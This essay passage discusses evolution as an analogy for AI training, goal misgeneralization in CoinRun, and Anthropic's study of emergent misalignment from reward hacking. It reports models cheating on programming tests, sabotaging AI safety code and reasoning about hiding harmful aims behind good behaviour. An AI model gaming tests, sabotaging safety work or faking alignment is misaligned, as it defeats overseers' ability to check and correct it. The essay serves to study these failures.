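Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of training. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he compares the genome to the code that engineers write for a learning program, which sets up a learning algorithm and a reward. In this comparison, evolution corresponds to the engineers and learning during a lifetime corresponds to training, so contraception illustrates a different failure than it does when evolution is compared to training.

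| | If evolution is the training | If evolution is the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic fitness | The reward | The intended target |
| Hunger, pain and other innate drives | Part of the trained system's goals | The reward |
| Learning during a lifetime | The trained system at work | The training |
| What contraception illustrates | A system may not pursue its reward | A reward may not capture the target |

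On the first reading, contraception is a failure of inner alignment, as Hubinger and colleagues intended. On the second, it looks more like reward hacking, since people get what their drives reward without the reproduction that used to follow. Byrnes thinks culture tends to drift in this direction as technology improves. But learning does not always turn the reward into the goal. Byrnes does not want to take cocaine, for example, although it would strongly activate his brain's reward system.

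Byrnes illustrates what the second reading implies for AI by imagining a designer called Ev, who wants people to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a learning algorithm and sensible drives, tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and most countries have fewer than 2.1 births per woman. Byrnes remarks that if people cared explicitly about genetic fitness, they would offer their life savings to become sperm donors.

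Other writers, including Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, think Ev should be fairly pleased, because people have not died out, most still want children, and their descendants might one day settle other planets. Byrnes replies that the answer depends on what Ev wanted, which the storyteller decides. He concludes only that she would be surprised, and that developers might be too.

Ev also left her creations alone for 100,000 years, which developers don't have to do. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes this as a difference in slack, the room a learner has before an outside process corrects it. Training that gives feedback on every answer leaves little slack, while an agent that works alone for a long time or chooses its own training data has more.

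*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task resembles breeding more than natural selection. A breeder can choose animals for the trait that matters and change the test when it goes wrong. But a breeder who judges dogs by their behaviour still does not see what produces that behaviour, so the comparison addresses the warning about poor objectives better than the one about hidden goals.

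Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and training differ, but think the differences make matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that evolution had to describe a whole brain through a genome of 3 billion DNA letters, or about 750 megabytes. Genes that make people genuinely friendly were a compact way to make them seem friendly. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly and can store far more patterns. Their example, Llama 3.1 405B, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, over a thousand times as much as the genome, so a network like it has room to learn how friendly people talk without becoming friendly.

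The missing bottleneck can also weaken the warning. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that having to encode a brain in a limited genome favoured compact methods such as search, because a search procedure can replace a long list of separate behaviours. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, so this pressure towards systems with goals of their own is weaker in training. We therefore can't tell from the size of the genome whether trained systems will be safer or more dangerous than evolved ones.

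Replying to CuriousApe11 (2023) in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, Byrnes still regards evolution as mostly the designer of a learning algorithm, but he finds it a perfectly good illustration that a system trained with a reward need not have the goal of maximising that reward. Experiments are needed to establish how often this happens in neural networks, since the claim is only that it can happen.

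### Networks in changed conditions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave a well-known early example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. The reward was meant to teach the agent to collect the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made this failure less common.

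In another of their games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When keys were plentiful, the agent went on collecting more than it could use. This resembles the human taste for sugar, which was useful when sugar was scarce.

Pope's objection about separate training runs does not apply here, because the same weights produced both the good and the bad behaviour. But the agents may not have had goals in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, since a habit of running to the right would produce the same result in CoinRun without any internal search. The researchers also knew which feature of the levels to change, and a developer of a more general system might not.

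Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found a change that would have been harder to foresee. The researchers continued training a pretrained model on data that included documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats would work. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave more on separate tests, although it had never been rewarded for that other misbehaviour.

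In one test, the model worked on the code of an AI safety project, including a tool to detect reward hacking, and tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In another test, the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, and in half of its responses it reasoned about hiding harmful aims by appearing to behave well.

The researchers first tried ordinary safety training with chat-style questions. The model then behaved well in similar conversations, but some misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating worked better, as did adding a single line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable. With that line, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers' explanation is that the model had learned in pretraining to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and permission to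 cheat weakened the association.

This effect depends on what a model learned from human text before it received any rewards, so evolution has no obvious counterpart to it. The effect bears more directly on Pope's expectation that rewarding an action mainly makes similar actions more likely in similar circumstances. For this model, the actions that counted as similar ranged from cheating on a test to sabotaging safety research, and one sentence in the prompt narrowed that range. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports inconsistent results, so the effect is not universal.

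### What height leaves out

Anthropic's model learned to exploit the tests and earn the reward whether or not it had permission to cheat. One version was much more likely to sabotage other work, but a chart of the reward would not have shown this. Height in the landscape measures how well a network performs under its training conditions. Networks with different goals, or one with a goal and another with a mere habit, can be at the same height if they behave equally well under those conditions.

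In the maze example, a developer can separate the two goals by changing a few of the mazes. If every door in training is red, the door-seeker and the red-seeker both score 1, so their relative frequency stays the same. Suppose the developer changes 2% of the mazes so that the door is blue and a red object stands elsewhere. The red-seeker's average score falls to 0.98, while the door-seeker's stays at 1. Under the growth law for competing solutions, if red-seeking starts out ten times as common, door-seeking catches up after ln(10)/0.02, or about 115 units of time.

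The remedy works only if the developer has thought of colour. It also distinguishes only between those two goals. If every door were rectangular, an agent that seeks rectangular things would pass too. Developers can look for such differences by testing the trained network in altered conditions or by examining its internal computations, but a higher score on the original mazes would not reveal them.
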